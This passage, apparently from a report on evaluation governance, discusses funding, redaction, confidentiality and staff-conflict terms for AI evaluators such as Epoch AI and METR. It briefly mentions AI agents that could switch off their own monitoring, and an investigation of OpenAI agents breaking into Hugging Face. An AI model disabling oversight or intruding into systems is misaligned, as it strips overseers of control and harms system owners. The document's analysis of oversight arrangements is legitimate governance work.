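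Corrections can favour one company even when each correction is right. Suppose OpenAI pays for an audit that checks only problems where its own model's answer differs from the official one. The auditors will find mistakes that lost OpenAI points, but miss mistakes that lost Google points or gave OpenAI points it had not earned. Epoch AI has not described the audit in this detail, so it may have worked differently. A benchmark's owner can avoid this bias by having people check every problem, or a random sample, without knowing how any model answered. It should then test all the models again on the corrected set.

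### Clauses for an agreement

A page of contract terms could have prevented most of what went wrong with FrontierMath. The table adds terms for other problems that arise when a company pays for research or gives researchers access.

| What can go wrong | What the two sides can agree |
|---|---|
| Readers trust a score without knowing that the tested company paid for the test | Either side may disclose the funder, the work and who can see the data from the day they sign |
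| Contributors help a company they would have refused to work for | The research organisation tells them who is paying, who will own their work and who will see it before they start |
| A developer adjusts its models to suit the test | The developer may use the data only for purposes listed in writing |
| A developer announces a score that nobody can check | The holdout set is ready before anyone announces a result |
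| A company blocks an unwelcome report | The research organisation may publish without the company's approval |
| A company uses secrecy to remove embarrassing evidence | The company may redact only listed kinds of information, and the report shows where it has done so |
| A fee rewards a favourable result | The company pays the same amount whatever the findings |
| A company leaves when the results look bad | Once testing has begun, the research organisation may report that the company left and publish what it has found |

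The terms on data use need the most careful wording. A contract that bans only "training" would let a developer use the test problems to choose between versions of a model, or pay people to write hundreds of similar problems. The contract could instead allow the developer to run the test on finished models a fixed number of times and ban every other use.

A written promise not to train on test data is still hard to enforce, because outsiders usually can't see a company's training data. Companies also sometimes train on test data without noticing. But a written promise is riskier to break, since an employee who discovers a breach has something definite to report. The company could also keep a record of everyone who opens the test files and let the research organisation inspect it.

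A holdout set gives better protection because it doesn't rely on trust, though a small one can detect only large effects. Suppose a model solves 25 percent of the 250 problems whose solutions its developer has. Even if the model gained nothing from that access, its score on 50 equally difficult holdout problems would usually vary by chance between 12 and 38 percent. The holdout set would therefore reveal that a model had memorised the answers, but not that its developer's access had raised its score by three or four points.

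The research organisation should choose the holdout problems at random before it delivers the others, so that the two sets are equally difficult. It should also keep control of the solutions for as long as people use the test. OpenAI owned the FrontierMath holdout problems even though it did not have the solutions, so a contract should prevent the developer from demanding the solutions later. OpenAI had the problem statements and could have paid mathematicians to solve them. Withholding the statements as well would be safer, but the developer may still see them when someone tests its model on the developer's computers.

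If a company refuses to delay a product launch until the holdout set is ready, the contract could let it announce its own score as long as it also says that it had access to the answers and that nobody independent has checked the result. With that disclosure, readers of the o3 announcement would have known how much weight to give the 25 percent score.

Besiroglu's regret suggests that he thought better terms were possible, although Epoch AI was a small nonprofit negotiating with a rich company, and OpenAI might have walked away. Other funders have since shown interest. Coefficient Giving gave $70,000 for improvements to FrontierMath in March 2025, and Schmidt Sciences paid for the pilot of FrontierMath: Open Problems. A smaller benchmark without OpenAI's money might have been more useful than a larger one whose results people doubted.

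### METR's unpaid reviews

METR does not charge the companies it assesses, but it has to agree with them on what it can see and publish. It publishes principles for working with AI companies, and its reports describe the terms of individual projects.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim about Claude Opus 4.6. The review began on 6 March, when Anthropic gave a small team at METR a confidential document with more of its evidence. The team could also question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April.

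Anthropic decided which evidence METR saw, and this mattered most for Anthropic's survey of 16 employees. The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer was "unlikely", meaning anything below 50 percent. Five people initially gave a different answer. Anthropic spoke to them again and reported that no participant believed the model met the company's threshold.

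METR learned from its correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five employees had never directly answered the question. Outsiders could not have learned this from the public report. But METR received only summaries of the conversations, so it could not check whether anyone had pushed the employees toward a more reassuring answer. It had no reason to think anyone had, but it noted that people may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey.

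Under a mutual confidentiality agreement, Anthropic could redact sensitive information from METR's review, and METR could tell readers if it did. Anthropic could also veto the whole review because the two were still testing the process. It made no redactions and allowed METR to publish its criticism.

A veto can distort the public record even if a company rarely uses it. Suppose an evaluator writes ten reviews and the company blocks the two worst. Readers will see eight honest reviews and get too favourable an impression of the company. The evaluator may also soften a harsh review to get it published.

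Anthropic's agreement reduced this danger by letting METR say publicly throughout the process that it was reviewing the report. If the review had never appeared, journalists and other researchers could have asked why. OpenAI's contract with Epoch AI gave the public no similar notice. METR says it wants to end general vetoes and let companies review its work only for redactions.

METR handled Anthropic's corrections well. Anthropic planned to change its report after reading the criticism, so METR wrote one review of the original and another that allowed for the expected changes. METR published both and recommended the first. If it had published only the second, its list of problems would have omitted a miscounted answer. Other evaluators could reserve the same right to publish findings on the version they originally received.

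### How redactions change what readers can check

A redaction does little harm if the conclusions don't depend on it. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, METR staff member Lucas Sato listed what METR had removed, including details of a checklist of OpenAI's assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background to an interim report that METR had given OpenAI. He said none of it had affected METR's conclusions. METR also said that no redacted information was important to the conclusions of its four-company *Frontier Risk Report*, except where the report noted otherwise.

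METR has also checked the redactions companies make in their own reports. METR (2025) concluded that Anthropic's cuts to an early report on sabotage by its models were justified on balance and accurately marked. For a later sabotage report, on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again saw the unredacted text and judged the cuts against four criteria. These reviews help readers who can't see the missing passages, but only if the company gives the reviewer everything. METR warned after the 2025 review that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game them.

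Anthropic had summarised some of its evidence without publishing it, and in the May review METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have published more. A company can therefore leave inconvenient evidence out of a report without any redaction to show that something is missing.

The redactions were much more serious in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI.

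Anthropic gave METR a great deal of access, which METR describes in a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR saw test scores for unreleased models, data on computing power, and internal surveys and analyses. It also interviewed about 15 important staff members, though not about the most sensitive subjects. Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant information.

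In return, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, and could tell readers whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. These terms appear in METR's redaction statement, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR's findings did depend significantly on the redacted material.

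METR acknowledged that the public could not assess the evidence independently and had to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another competent team might have read it differently.

Some of METR's conclusions are easier to check than others. It published an estimate that Anthropic's scores on a combined set of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other researchers can compare this with the scores of Anthropic's public models. METR also said it had seen no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop progress over the next 12 months. Outsiders can't check the analysis behind that claim because, according to thezvi, Anthropic redacted it. METR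 also said that its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

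This argument for secrecy is better than the ones companies usually have, because a safety organisation should not want to help every developer speed up. But it gives Anthropic a safety reason to hide the same information it would want to hide for business reasons, and Anthropic alone decided how much to remove. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public. Faster progress might attract investors but alarm regulators, so it is hard to guess which findings the company would have most wanted to hide.

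The agreement still let METR publicly criticise Anthropic's August risk report. METR had seen both the public and private versions, and said that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Readers may not be able to check that statement fully, but they know it comes from an organisation that has seen the private version.

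Evaluators could get a fairer result by letting a third party, such as a government institute or a second evaluator, settle disputes about redactions. The third party could read the full report under the same confidentiality rules and judge whether each redaction was necessary and whether the redacted evidence supported the conclusions. Thezvi has proposed that the US Congress demand the full report from Anthropic. Agreeing from the start to share it with a trusted body would be less confrontational and would not depend on politicians taking an interest.

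### Narrower rules for METR's team inside Anthropic

In a separate arrangement with METR, Anthropic accepted stricter limits on its control over publication. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported on 15 October 2026 that six METR employees had received Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems. Their access is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish what it finds about risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic may redact only limited kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of how its models work.

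| Project | What Anthropic can remove or block | What METR can tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| Review published in May 2026 | Sensitive information, or the whole review | That the review is under way, and whether Anthropic redacted anything |
| Assessment published in November 2026 | Any non-public information | Its overall conclusions, whether Anthropic made redactions, and whether the findings depend on them |
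| Team inside Anthropic, announced in October 2026 | Limited kinds of information | Its findings, without prior approval |

The change from a general veto to a limited list, made within about five months, is a big improvement. How much it helps will depend on how Anthropic interprets the list. If "certain details of how its models work" includes every method that makes research faster, Anthropic could hide much of the same evidence again. The agreement would be stronger if it gave examples of what each category covers and required Anthropic to name the category for every redaction.

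Even an unrestricted right to publish is of little use to evaluators who never see the important evidence. The METR team has an advantage because it can look for documents itself instead of waiting for Anthropic to choose some. An agreement could protect this access by requiring the company to record each request it refuses and letting the evaluator publish the number of refusals and the general subject of each.

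### Confidentiality rules inside METR

Companies have good reason to worry about leaks, and an evaluator that can keep secrets is more likely to get access. METR gives each unreleased model a codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers evaluating it see its answers. They make a private copy of METR's testing code for each evaluation. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews.

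Some of METR's precautions guard against very indirect leaks. It warns staff about calendar entries that appear on screens outside meeting rooms, and about betting on prediction markets when they may have inside knowledge. Staff should also avoid confirming that METR doesn't have access to a model, because people could work out which model it was testing if it denied having access to each of the others.

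These precautions can't remove the risk entirely. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and later searched METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they did not get any sensitive information.

METR also restricts what its staff can say about AI companies. They must base their comments on public information alone, and should avoid sweeping claims, such as that no company has anything close to a certain capability, except in official communications. This stops a researcher from revealing a secret through a casual remark. It also means that someone who knows the public badly underestimates an unreleased model may not be allowed to correct the mistake.

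An evaluator's secrecy agreement needs an exception for serious danger. Suppose a researcher finds that a company's agents can switch off the system that monitors them, and the company refuses to act. The agreement could let the evaluator tell a named government body after giving the company a week to respond, or immediately if people could be hurt sooner. The evaluator would not have to publish instructions for exploiting the weakness. Without this exception, the evaluator would have to either break its contract or keep quiet about the danger.

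### Payment terms and withdrawal

A payment schedule can have the same effect as a fee that depends on the result, even if the contract bans such fees. Suppose a company agrees to pay $400,000 for an evaluation, with half due when it "accepts" the report. A small evaluator that needs the second $200,000 for salaries has a strong reason to make the report acceptable to the company. The contract could instead make the second payment due when the evaluator delivers the report, and let the company withhold it only if the evaluator hasn't done the agreed tests.

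Unpaid evaluators need a similar clause about access and free tokens. A company could respond to an unwelcome finding by shortening an evaluator's access or cutting off the free tokens the evaluator uses for other research. The two sides can prevent this by fixing the length of access and the number of free tokens before the work begins. The company could still end access early for a security breach, as long as it gives the reason in writing and the evaluator can say publicly that its access ended early.

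The rules for leaving a project also need to be clear before anyone knows the results. METR let companies withdraw from its *Frontier Risk Report* without public disclosure, which probably made it easier to recruit them for a pilot. But suppose six companies join such a project and two leave after seeing their private results. A report on the remaining four could be entirely accurate and still make the industry look safer than it is.

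A fairer rule would let a company withdraw without publicity before it provides its model or any confidential evidence. After that, the evaluator could name the company, say when it withdrew and publish its findings so far, with the same limits on redaction as before. The evaluator would also keep its test records, under the same confidentiality rules, in case someone later challenged the results.

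Some companies would refuse these terms, so the evaluator might have to start with fewer companies. It could still offer a private trial to a company that wanted to learn how the process worked, provided that neither side later cited the trial as evidence that the company's models were safe.

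## Handling the personal conflicts of staff, advisers and board members

Even if an evaluator can publish without a company's approval, its report may be slanted if the author is married to one of the company's managers or hopes to work there. Organisations usually manage these personal conflicts in four steps. Each person lists their interests, someone with no stake in the matter assesses those interests, the organisation chooses a remedy, and everyone updates their list from time to time, since people marry, change jobs and buy shares.

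### How Coefficient Giving does it

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* has extra rules for grant investigators, the staff who examine possible grants and recommend them. Each investigator keeps a list of relationships that might overlap with their grants and must update it at least once a year. The list covers family, romantic partners, close friends, past employers, mentors, people they have mentored and anyone who supports them financially.

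The legal team reads the lists, consults the organisation's leaders and recommends what to do. It may tell the investigator to inform the grant's other approvers, bring in an independent reviewer, or take the investigator off the grant. The choice depends on how strong the conflict is, how likely it is to cause bias or look unfair, and whether anyone else could reasonably do the review. Investigators must also remind their manager and the other approvers of the conflict whenever they start considering a grant or its renewal.

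Coefficient Giving never faults people for disclosing too much, but it may treat a failure to disclose as a performance issue. This makes sense, because an unnecessary disclosure takes up a few minutes of a lawyer's time, while an undisclosed conflict may come to light after the grantee has spent the money.

Investigators decide for themselves who counts as a close friend, which is the weak point. AI safety is a small field, and two people who have shared an office for five years might honestly disagree about whether they are close. An organisation could get more consistent answers by asking about facts, such as whether the two have lived together, gone on holiday together or lent each other money.

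Under the policy, staff should also refuse gifts from grantees if they can do so politely, and disclose any gift worth more than $50 that they can't refuse. They need approval in advance for any outside wages or fees, even at the market rate. An evaluator could apply the same approval rule when an AI company offers one of the evaluator's researchers $5,000 to give a talk.

An older version, on Open Philanthropy's website in August 2025, separated one-off conflicts from continuing ones. If a grantee offers to pay for an investigator's trip, she can end the conflict by declining. If her husband is an executive at the grantee, the conflict will recur at every renewal, so it makes sense to assign that grantee permanently to a different investigator.

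A group of five people has no legal team to read the lists, so the director is the obvious choice to read everyone else's. The director's own list should go to a board member or an outside lawyer.

### Disclosure and the 2017 grant to OpenAI

Disclosure is the easiest remedy for a conflict of interest, and Open Philanthropy relied on it for one of its best-known grants. In 2017 it recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a nonprofit. It disclosed on its page about the grant that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela and joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement.

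This disclosure was unusually frank. Readers who knew about the house and the engagement could discount Open Philanthropy's reasons for the grant, but they couldn't tell by how much. The relationships might have led Open Philanthropy to overrate OpenAI, and might also have given it a better understanding of OpenAI than any other funder had. An assessment by someone who knew the field and had no ties to OpenAI would have helped more, though there were few such people in 2017.

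The board seat caused a separate problem, because a director owes loyalty to the organisation, while a funder has to be ready to stop funding it. The best defence of the seat is that it gave a funder worried about AI risk some say in how OpenAI was run, which money alone might not have done.

Coefficient Giving now generally discourages its staff from joining nonprofit boards, especially those of its grantees. The August 2025 version of its public rules had no section on this, so the advice seems to be a fairly recent addition. Staff who want to help a grantee can give it detailed feedback or become board observers, who attend meetings without being directors. Observers still hear confidential information, though. For example, an observer who learns in confidence that a grantee's best researcher is about to leave has to decide whether to tell the colleague who is considering the grantee's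 next grant.

### Recusal in a small field

Apollo Research is stricter about money. Its rule removes people with a financial interest from an evaluation and doesn't offer a second reviewer as an alternative. The rule is easy to apply to a researcher who owns shares in OpenAI. It's less clear what happens if her husband owns them, or if she left OpenAI a month ago and most of her friends still work there, because the published rule doesn't mention partners, friends or past employers. Apollo Research has shared only some of its internal policy and may cover these cases elsewhere.

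METR's public statement is broader and less specific. METR promises to mitigate conflicts of interest "where possible" and to disclose any that remain in its reports on companies, and it leaves the details to a separate policy. This wording lets METR keep a conflicted expert on a project if it discloses the conflict. That may be the right decision if she is the only person who understands the tests, but readers then need to know what she did, because a researcher who set up the software had less chance to slant the findings than one who wrote the conclusions.

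EA Funds, a grantmaker connected with effective altruism, often faced personal conflicts because its fund managers knew many applicants. An early version of its internal policy told managers to disclose a conflict to the chair of their fund. They had to say roughly how serious the concern was, but not whether the person was a friend or a lover. This probably made managers more willing to disclose conflicts, though it also gave the chair less information.

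By default, a manager with a conflict of interest took no part in discussing or voting on the grant, and gave up access to the document where colleagues assessed it, so that those colleagues could speak freely. If the applicant was the manager's partner or best friend, the colleagues also moved their votes out of the shared database and into that document. They could still ask the recused manager for information, as they might ask any referee.

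The policy made an exception for grants that only someone with a conflict of interest could judge. EA Funds would first try to pass the application to another good grantmaker. If that was too difficult, it preferred an evaluation by the conflicted person to no evaluation or a much worse one. The chair and the executive director had to discuss the case carefully first. The policy gave the example of an AI safety researcher who shares a house with the only person who understands the work.

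The exception is reasonable for small grants. If EA Funds had refused every application of this kind, it would have penalised researchers for working in a field with few experts, many of whom live together. But a housemate is also well placed to get a weak project funded, because no one else can tell that it is weak. A fund could reduce this risk by making the first grant small, having the housemate write down in advance what the project should achieve, and asking someone else to check the results before renewing the grant.

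The same exception would be much harder to defend for a verdict on whether a company's model is safe, because a lenient verdict could help the company release a dangerous model, while a bad grant wastes some money. If the only available expert has a serious conflict, the evaluator could publish the expert's measurements and leave the verdict to someone else.

Recusal also works only if the person gets no information about the matter and has no influence over it. An evaluator could use confidentiality levels like METR's to keep a recused colleague out of a project's files, but these can't stop the rest of the team from knowing which result she would like. If she is their manager, they may try to please her even if they never discuss the project with her.

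### Selling shares

Coefficient Giving also bars its staff from trading the securities of companies on a restricted list, and from trading anything on the basis of material non-public information (unpublished facts that could move a price). The rules cover individual shares and bets on prediction markets, but not index funds.

These rules stop people from profiting from confidential information. They don't remove the conflict of interest for someone who already owns shares, and a strict ban on trading could even prevent her from selling them. An organisation can solve this by letting staff sell on a date fixed well in advance, so they can't use what they know to time the sale.

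Stock options need particular care because their value can change much faster than the share price. An option is a right to buy a share later at a set price. Suppose a researcher has options to buy 10,000 shares at $80 each, and the shares trade at $100. She could make $200,000 by using the options now. If the share price fell 10 percent to $90, her profit would halve to $100,000. A form that covers only shares would miss this interest. MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* (2025) avoids this gap by counting options as equity.

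Beth Barnes, who worked at OpenAI before she founded METR, wrote in an online comment that she had sold all her OpenAI equity to minimise any real or perceived conflict with METR's work. She would have done so sooner, but she could sell only occasionally. OpenAI also did not allow her to donate the shares, put them in a donor-advised fund or give them to another employee. Instead, in September 2021, she made a legally binding pledge to donate 80 percent of any OpenAI equity.

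A pledge like this reduces the conflict but doesn't end it. If someone has $1 million in shares and has pledged 80 percent of them, she loses $100,000 when the price halves and her chosen charities lose $400,000. She may well care more about the charities' loss than her own.

Barnes's experience also shows that an evaluator can't require every new employee to sell their shares within 30 days. Many Anthropic employees, for example, can't sell until spring 2027. If an evaluator hired one this winter and she could keep her shares after leaving Anthropic, it might have to keep her away from Anthropic's models until then.

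Selling investments that create a conflict is harder still for professional investors. Ian Hogarth had invested in Anthropic and other AI companies and co-founded the venture capital firm Plural before he took charge of the UK government's AI taskforce in June 2023. People in his position can sell shares they own directly, but they usually can't sell a venture fund's holdings just to resolve a personal conflict. Recusal doesn't help much either when their job is to run an organisation that examines the leading AI companies.

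Evaluators should pay attention to their staff's shares even if friendships bias judgement more. Some employees of AI companies argue that their friends and colleagues influence them far more than money does, and they may be right. A researcher who has dinner with Anthropic staff every week will find it awkward to accuse them of carelessness, even if she owns no shares in the company. But people are bad at noticing what influences them. Financial conflicts are also easier to remove, since an evaluator can ask staff to sell their shares but can hardly ask them to end friendships.

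### Promises not to criticise a former employer

Evaluators should also ask new staff what agreements they have signed with former employers. When Barnes left OpenAI, she signed what she calls a "secret general release" containing a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. METR has since evaluated several of OpenAI's models.

Barnes assumed at the time that the clause did not cover reasonable or factual criticism, and her later legal advice was that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable. OpenAI eventually told her by email that it would release her from the clause. It is unclear whether the email is legally binding, because the agreement's terms allow changes only in a document both sides sign.

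Barnes does not recall fear of a financial penalty ever affecting her decisions. She thinks the agreement probably had some effect, because she wanted AI companies to see her as someone who keeps her word and can handle confidential information. This influence is hard to remove because METR needs that reputation to get access to unreleased models.

Barnes thinks that releasing researchers from non-disparagement clauses would solve only a small part of the problem, because other pressures do more to keep them quiet. Confidentiality agreements already rule out any criticism based on what someone saw inside a company. Companies also have informal power over a critic, since they can become less willing to collaborate with her, enforce secrecy more strictly against her, or make life harder for her friends who still work there. And many researchers want to be seen as neutral experts, not campaigners.

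A secret agreement with a company may forbid an evaluator's employee from mentioning that the agreement exists, even on a conflict of interest form. The evaluator could get around this by asking each company it assesses to promise in writing not to enforce such clauses against any of the evaluator's staff. Nobody would then have to reveal who had signed one. This is worth doing, since an honest company would give up very little by agreeing.

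### Moving between evaluators, funders and companies

People in AI safety often change employers. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes the January 2026 launch of AVERI, an AI auditing organisation run by Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research and AGI readiness teams. Ajeya Cotra, who used to work on AI grants at Open Philanthropy, is now on METR's technical staff. So is Jean-Stanislas Denain, who co-wrote Epoch AI's benchmark paper with researchers from Google DeepMind. Karnofsky moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic.

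Evaluators gain a lot from hiring people who have worked, or could work, at AI companies. Barnes explains in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that these companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on the details of how they trained their models. METR therefore wants researchers who might otherwise work at those companies. AVERI argues in its founding framework that a credible audit needs deep access to non-public information, and a former employee has a better idea of which documents to ask for.

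An evaluator's employee who used to work at an AI company may be too kind to her old colleagues, or too harsh if she left after a quarrel. During her first year, the evaluator could have her suggest where to look for problems and have others judge what they find. This would keep most of the benefit of her knowledge, which a complete ban on working on her old company's models would waste.

A researcher's possible future employer is a bigger worry than a past one, because she still has something to gain from it. Suppose she earns $300,000 at an evaluator and thinks an AI company might soon offer her $900,000. She may wonder how a harsh report would affect her chances, even if nobody at the company has promised her anything. This might not always make her more lenient, since a company may want to hire whoever finds the most serious flaws in its systems. But it may be less willing to hire someone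 who embarrassed it in public.

A sensible rule would require staff to report immediately when they apply for a job at a company or talk seriously with its recruiter, and would take them off work involving that company until they have turned the job down or left. Many people won't want their boss to know they are looking for another job, so they could instead tell a board member or an outside lawyer, who would ask for the reassignment without giving a reason. This wouldn't keep the job search private in a team of five, because everyone would guess the reason.

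Some professions use waiting periods, which stop people from joining an organisation they recently oversaw, or from overseeing one they recently left. The published rules of Coefficient Giving and Apollo Research do not set any, and neither does METR's short statement. Coefficient Giving asks investigators about prior employers but lets its legal team decide whether an old job still matters.

Waiting periods for departing staff would be hard to introduce. California, where METR is based, voids most agreements that stop people from taking another job. Waiting periods would also make an evaluator less attractive to the researchers it most wants to hire. The evaluator could instead pay departing staff to spend their last months on work that doesn't involve their next employer. At $400,000 a year for each member of staff, six months of this would cost $200,000 per person, although the evaluator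 would still get some useful work in return.

An easier precaution is to review a researcher's work after she leaves to join an AI company. The evaluator could ask someone else to reread everything she wrote about that company in her last year and check whether the evidence supported it. This can't undo a lenient report that has already influenced a release, but knowing that a colleague will check might deter researchers from favouring a future employer.

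### A reviewer whose husband owns shares

The right remedy often depends on the size of the organisation. Suppose Nina, a researcher at an evaluator, is about to assess a new model from a listed AI company. Her husband owns shares in the company that he bought years ago, now worth $400,000. If a damning report cut the share price by 5 percent, the couple would lose $20,000.

Nina owns nothing herself, so a rule that covered only her own investments would miss the conflict. MIT includes the interests of a spouse or domestic partner. Berkeley Lab's *Conflict of Interest in Research* (2025) is stricter. It bars employees from any substantial role in certain research agreements, even as advisers, if they know that they or a near relative have a significant holding. Limiting the rule to holdings that employees know about is fair, but it gives them a reason not to ask their relatives. An evaluator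 could require Nina to ask her husband about his investments once a year.

| Remedy | In a team of five | In a team of fifty |
|---|---|---|
| Tell colleagues and readers | Her four colleagues soon know, but may find it awkward to question her | People on the project may not know unless the evaluator tells them formally |
| Add a second reviewer | Only one colleague understands the tests, and he works with her every day | Someone from another team can check her work |
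| Recuse her | The evaluator loses half its expertise, and she will probably overhear the results | Several others can replace her, and the evaluator can keep her out of the files |
| Sell the shares | This ends the conflict if her husband agrees | This ends the conflict if her husband agrees |

The team of fifty should recuse Nina. It loses very little by doing so, and doesn't have to ask her husband to do anything.

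The team of five should first ask whether he would sell his shares, ideally before the tests begin, so that neither he nor Nina can profit from the results. It can't force him, since he doesn't work there, and he may face a large tax bill. If he refuses, Nina could teach her colleague to run the tests, and the colleague could write the conclusions. The evaluator could then pay a specialist from another organisation to check them, under the same confidentiality rules, and tell readers about the shares. If the company won't let an outside specialist see the evidence, the evaluator should probably turn the project down.

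If Nina's husband works for the company, selling his shares is no longer enough, because the company still pays his salary and might give him more shares every year. If Nina runs the team of fifty, she can stay out of the assessment, but she still decides the pay and promotion of the people doing it. The board would then have to take over those decisions for the project's staff and receive the report directly from them.

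## Disclosing funders and conflicts

If Nina's small team keeps her on the project, it has to tell readers about her husband's shares. Saying only that "one of our researchers has a family connection to the company" would be true but nearly useless, since the connection could be a cousin who works in the canteen or $400,000 of stock. Readers need enough detail to judge how strong the conflict is and which parts of the work it could have affected.

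### What to disclose

Here is an invented disclosure for a paid evaluation:

> Company X paid us $180,000 between March and June 2026 to test its model for deception. This was about 6 percent of our income for the year. The company also gave us free use of the model, worth about $60,000 at public prices. Company X saw a draft and could remove trade secrets. It removed two paragraphs, and neither affected our conclusions. One of the three authors worked at Company X until 2024 and has since sold her shares. She ran the tests but did not write the conclusions.

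The share of income matters as much as the amount, because $180,000 could keep a group of five running but would hardly affect METR. The dates help because a payment that arrives a month after a favourable report looks worse than one made three years before it. The last two sentences point a sceptical reader to how the author ran the tests.

Help in kind is the easiest item to leave out of a disclosure because no money changes hands. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR took no payment from OpenAI for this work, but estimated that it used about $400,000 in free API credits, which pay for use of a company's models. Disclosing only that the work was unpaid would have left out these credits, which were worth nearly six times the smallest donation Epoch AI lists.

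### When to disclose

Contributors need to be the first to learn who is funding a project, while they can still refuse to take part. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems for the FrontierMath benchmark learned who had paid for it only after submitting them. If a funder insists on staying anonymous, the organisation can at least tell contributors whether the funder develops AI models and who will own the work they submit.

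The disclosure should appear in the report itself, preferably on the first page. It should also appear in the press release and the summary, since many people read only those.

The public needs a standing page that lists all of an organisation's contracts. A report can show that a company paid for one evaluation, but only a full list shows that it was the company's fifth. Private consultations may produce no report, in which case the page is the only place outsiders could learn about them.

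A standing page also needs a record of changes. Epoch AI's *Our Funding*, an earlier version of its current page, listed only donations of more than $100,000 and named Sentinel Bio as a collaborator, without an amount. The current page lists donations of $70,000 or more and includes Sentinel Bio as a donor of $80,000 in 2024 and $85,000 in 2025. Both changes are improvements, but a reader could discover them only by finding an old copy of the page.

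### How current practice compares

The table compares what four organisations say about funding and conflicts on their main pages, with a few details from their other publications.

| | Epoch AI | METR | Apollo Research | Coefficient Giving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named donors | Yes, from $70,000 | Many, followed by "many others" | None on its conflicts page, though it has announced its investors | Names Good Ventures as its largest partner |
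| Amounts | Yes, for all but one listed donor | Not on its funding page | No | Publishes amounts for grants it recommends |
| Contract clients | Yes, but may omit engagements under $30,000 | European AI Office | None on its conflicts page, though its research list names OpenAI | Not applicable to its grants |
| Contract fees | No | No, only "a small part of our income" | No, only that it generally asks for market value | Not applicable to its grants |
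| In-kind support | None listed | "Significant free tokens", with no total value | None listed | None listed |
| Staff conflicts | None listed, but it discloses its own AI shares | Promises to disclose unmitigated conflicts in its assessments of companies | Recuses people with financial interests, but lists no cases | Summarises its rules and has disclosed staff ties on a grant page |

Epoch AI's page is the most useful of the four for working out who supports the organisation. METR's page names many funders but gives no amounts, so a reader can't tell whether METR could survive losing any one of them. One entry is just "individuals from Jane Street", a trading firm, with no number of people. METR used to be open to gifts from some employees of AI companies but later banned them, and because the list is undated, a reader can't tell which gifts came before the ban.

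A funder's records can fill some of these gaps. Apollo Research's page on conflicts lists no donors, but Open Philanthropy published the amount of its general support grant and noted that it followed earlier support in June 2023. Such records are available only when funders publish their grants, and they don't show the fees companies pay. Apollo Research is now also developing products, so a complete disclosure would cover any sales of its monitoring tools as well as its evaluations.

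METR's promise to disclose conflicts in its reports is the most ambitious item in the table, and two of its reports from 2026 show mixed results. The Hugging Face investigation discloses a lot of useful information. METR reported the free credits, said that OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and said it had changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. It also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its conclusions. But the credits and this admission both appear in footnotes, which many readers skip.

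METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, explains the confidentiality agreement and Anthropic's power to veto publication. It doesn't mention payment, the free tokens METR gets from Anthropic, or whether any of the reviewers had a personal conflict. METR promises to disclose only conflicts it hasn't mitigated, so there may have been no personal ones to report, but readers can't tell whether that is why the review mentions none. METR could fix this by stating in every assessment what the company provided and whether anyone involved had a remaining conflict and, if so, what it was.

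### What happens after people disclose a conflict

*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah) found that virtually all policies on conflicts of interest rely on disclosure. In a well-known earlier experiment, however, disclosure left people worse off. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), which reported the experiment, concluded that people don't discount biased advice enough, and that advisers may give more biased advice once they have disclosed a conflict. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the full design and results.

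The experiment had 147 students, some of whom had to estimate the value of the coins in six jars. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Before estimating, they got written advice from another student, who had examined the jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. The estimators always earned more for being accurate. The researchers varied how they paid the advisers:

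- In the first group, advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and the estimator knew this.
- In the second, advisers earned more when the estimate was too high, and the estimator did not know.
- In the third, advisers also earned more when the estimate was too high, but a note in large bold type under the advice told the estimator so.

The jars held $18.16 on average.

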